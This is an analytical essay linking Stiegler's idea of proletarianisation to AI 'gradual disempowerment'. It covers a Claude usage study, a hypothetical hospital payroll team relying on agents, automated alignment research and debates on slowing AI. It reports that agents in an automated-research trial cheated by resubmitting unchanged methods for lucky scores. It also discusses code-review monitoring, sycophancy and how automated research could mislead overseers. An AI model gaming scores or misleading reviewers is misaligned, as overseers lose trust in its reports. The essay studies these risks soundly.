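*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on institutions than on what individuals know. It uses "alignment" for societies as well as machines, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. The economy stays aligned partly through people's explicit acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because it can't run without their work and thought.

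A shopper can buy coffee, for example, because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she has money to spend mainly because somebody needs her work too. If AI did nearly all the work, most money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would similarly have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist.

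Every AI system in this scenario could be doing what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. People might not notice at first, because they could get richer for years while their share of economic decisions shrank towards nothing.

Gradual disempowerment differs from proletarianisation because people can stop being needed without losing their knowledge. Stiegler's concept describes a mill worker in 1850 who had lost the weaver's craft but could still stop the mill by walking out with his workmates. A translator whom nobody hires any more has kept her knowledge but lost her bargaining power, which is the kind of loss gradual disempowerment describes.

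What Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment" connects the two harms. Companies and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A student who gives up Japanese in her first year because she expects machines to translate everything loses knowledge she would have had, before any machine has replaced her. Stiegler mostly described losses that follow delegation, so this idea is a useful addition to his account.

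The argument about states is weaker than the one about wages. Governments already support millions of pensioners whose work they don't need, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still depend on everyone else's work, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work mattered. That is true, but it also means we don't know how well voting alone would protect people.

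*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Gradual disempowerment does need machines that outcompete people in almost every role. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of the US economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They think AI will be different because it can compete across nearly all mental work. Proletarianisation can happen with much less capable machines. In the Turkish school trial, GPT-4 was already capable enough that pupils who relied on it learned less.

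### What people ask Claude to do for them

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

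The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a lenient test on such a short scale.

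It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of harm was rarer. Signs of actual harm appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs.

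The rates depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In many of the worrying cases, Claude had done what the user wanted. Some people asked it for complete messages to partners or relatives and sent them word for word. A few later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. This should worry alignment researchers, because developers use people's approval to train their models. Developers who rely on it too much could train a model to disempower people who are happy with the service.

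Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they don't know why. They measured this in conversations that people had chosen to rate, which aren't typical.

Someone who needs a script for every hard conversation with her husband is probably losing some of what Stiegler called *savoir-vivre*. The study can't confirm this because the researchers saw only single conversations and couldn't follow anyone over time. They also deliberately leave most loss of skill out of their definition of disempowerment. In their view, a sailor with GPS who forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. They count a lost skill only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

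This is a good corrective to Stiegler, whose vocabulary makes forgetting almost any skill sound tragic. But it also means that we can learn little about programmers from the low figure for software. If Claude writes flawless code that its user can't read, the conversation will probably be rated "none".

### A payroll team and its agents

Suppose six programmers maintain the payroll system for a group of hospitals. They start using one AI agent to write code and another to review it. The agents do as they are told, staff are paid correctly, and updates that used to take a month now take a day. After three years, the two most experienced programmers have left, and their replacements have never worked on the overtime rules themselves.

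The hospitals then sign a new agreement with the nurses' union. Two of its clauses conflict for nurses who work the night before a public holiday, and the coding agent asks which one takes priority. Nobody on the team knows how either answer would affect the rest of the system, so the manager tells the agent to do whatever is most sensible. It picks a reasonable interpretation, and some nurses earn less than they would have under the other interpretation.

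The agent obeyed, but the manager's order didn't contain a decision. Obedience protects people only if they know enough to give a meaningful order. As the team understands less of its own system, its orders will become vaguer and the agents will make more of the decisions.

An alignment researcher and a follower of Stiegler would investigate this team differently.

| | Alignment researcher | Follower of Stiegler |
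|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agents do something the team didn't intend | The team can't form or check an intention of its own |
| Evidence | Plant known faults and count how many the reviewing agent catches; search the agents' records for cheating | Have programmers find faults unaided before the agents arrive, a year later, and again after time to relearn |
| Remedy | Different models for coding and review, fewer permissions, human approval of risky changes | Some parts of the system written by people, older programmers paid to teach, reviewers who make their own assessment before seeing the agent's |

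Having a different model review the code can greatly reduce the number of mistakes that get through. Say the coding agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 1,000 changes. If the reviewing agent runs on a different model and misses 10% of them, two get through. If both agents run on the same model and the reviewer misses half because it has the same blind spots, ten get through.

But the researcher's last safeguard, human approval, depends on programmers staying in practice, as the follower of Stiegler wants. A programmer who can't tell a good change from a bad one will approve whatever the agents recommend. The follower of Stiegler also needs the researcher's results, because the planted faults show how often the agents need correcting, and so how much time the team should spend practicing.

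The manager might be able to solve this without anyone relearning programming. She could ask the agent to list the affected nurses and show what each would earn under either clause. She could then make a real decision, and check the agent's figures by working out three payslips by hand. Losing the ability to code would then be more like the sailor forgetting the stars. The programmers would still lose something, but the hospitals would keep the judgement they need.

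Stiegler's remedy also costs money every week, but its benefit appears only when something goes wrong. A rival that skips the teaching can charge the hospitals less. Such competition drives both enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment, so the team may lose its skill even if every member would prefer to keep it.

### Handing over alignment research

Alignment researchers now face the payroll team's choice in their own work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a trial by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about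 it, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed if it neglects one test.

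For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, each given up to eight hours, also developed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

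A laboratory manager could reasonably decide to stop paying people to invent and test such methods, but researchers learn to judge methods by inventing and testing them. Chen and colleagues still want people to choose the tests and refine the results, and they had the agents write papers so that people could understand each method. But there were 1,601 methods, and at half an hour per paper, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read about them all.

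Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the agents' code, so, as with the payroll team, the reviewer shared the author's blind spots. A later scan, also done by AI, found 39 cases of cheating. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

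*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people disastrously even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Before a laboratory releases a new model, someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that it is safe. This requires deciding what a test of honesty implies about a much more capable system, and whether several reassuring experiments share the same mistake. People are unreliable at such tasks. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to avoid the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain will be the ones people miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose a mistake, but here the laboratory might release a dangerous system first.

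Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect that human researchers will eventually resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. People on today's funding panels have usually done research themselves, but in twenty years a panel might consist of people who have only ever supervised AI agents.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument would hold even if researchers stayed as skilled as they are now. Stiegler's theory suggests that researchers' judgement will also get worse as the work gets harder to judge. Nobody has shown that this is happening. A laboratory could test it by having some junior researchers run their own experiments for a year while others only supervise agents, then asking both groups to find errors planted in research reports.

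Refusing to automate safety research is also dangerous. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because progress in capability is easier to measure. If companies automated everything except safety research, that gap would widen. For now, it makes sense to let agents work on failures that good tests can measure, as long as people still do some of this work by hand to get the practice they will need for judgements that can't be reduced to a test.

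### Does slowing down help?

Practice takes time, and in September 2026 the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. The break-in at Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its successors had convinced him. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among democracies, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him.

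Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants time for testing, better operations, and research into what happens inside models.

Stiegler held that adoption takes time, so he would probably have welcomed a slower pace. But Amodei wants to slow the development of more capable models, and people could still start using the existing ones as fast as they liked. The payroll team could hand over its work during the slowdown, and a pupil who let a chatbot do two years of homework would still miss two years of practice.

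Amodei comes close to Stiegler in places. He writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that AI can bring great good and great harm, and that the risks depend on the choices of those who build and govern it. Stiegler could have agreed with this. But Amodei's five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. These target developers and wouldn't require a hospital to keep staff who can work without the software.

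The embedded evaluators could help a little with Stiegler's concern, because companies would have to let in outsiders who learn how the systems are made and judge them independently. But the evaluators would need to protect their own skills, since even the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on AI for their analysis.

Others want a much longer delay. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, and he calls the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

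A slowdown of many years would suit Stiegler better than one of a year or two, since schools and laws have often taken decades to adapt to a new technique. But the parents in Saint-Denis needed more than time to learn to manage screens; somebody had to organise a course and pay for it. Governments could use a slowdown to train teachers in the same way, or to make hospitals practise working without their software. They could start either of these without an agreement with China.
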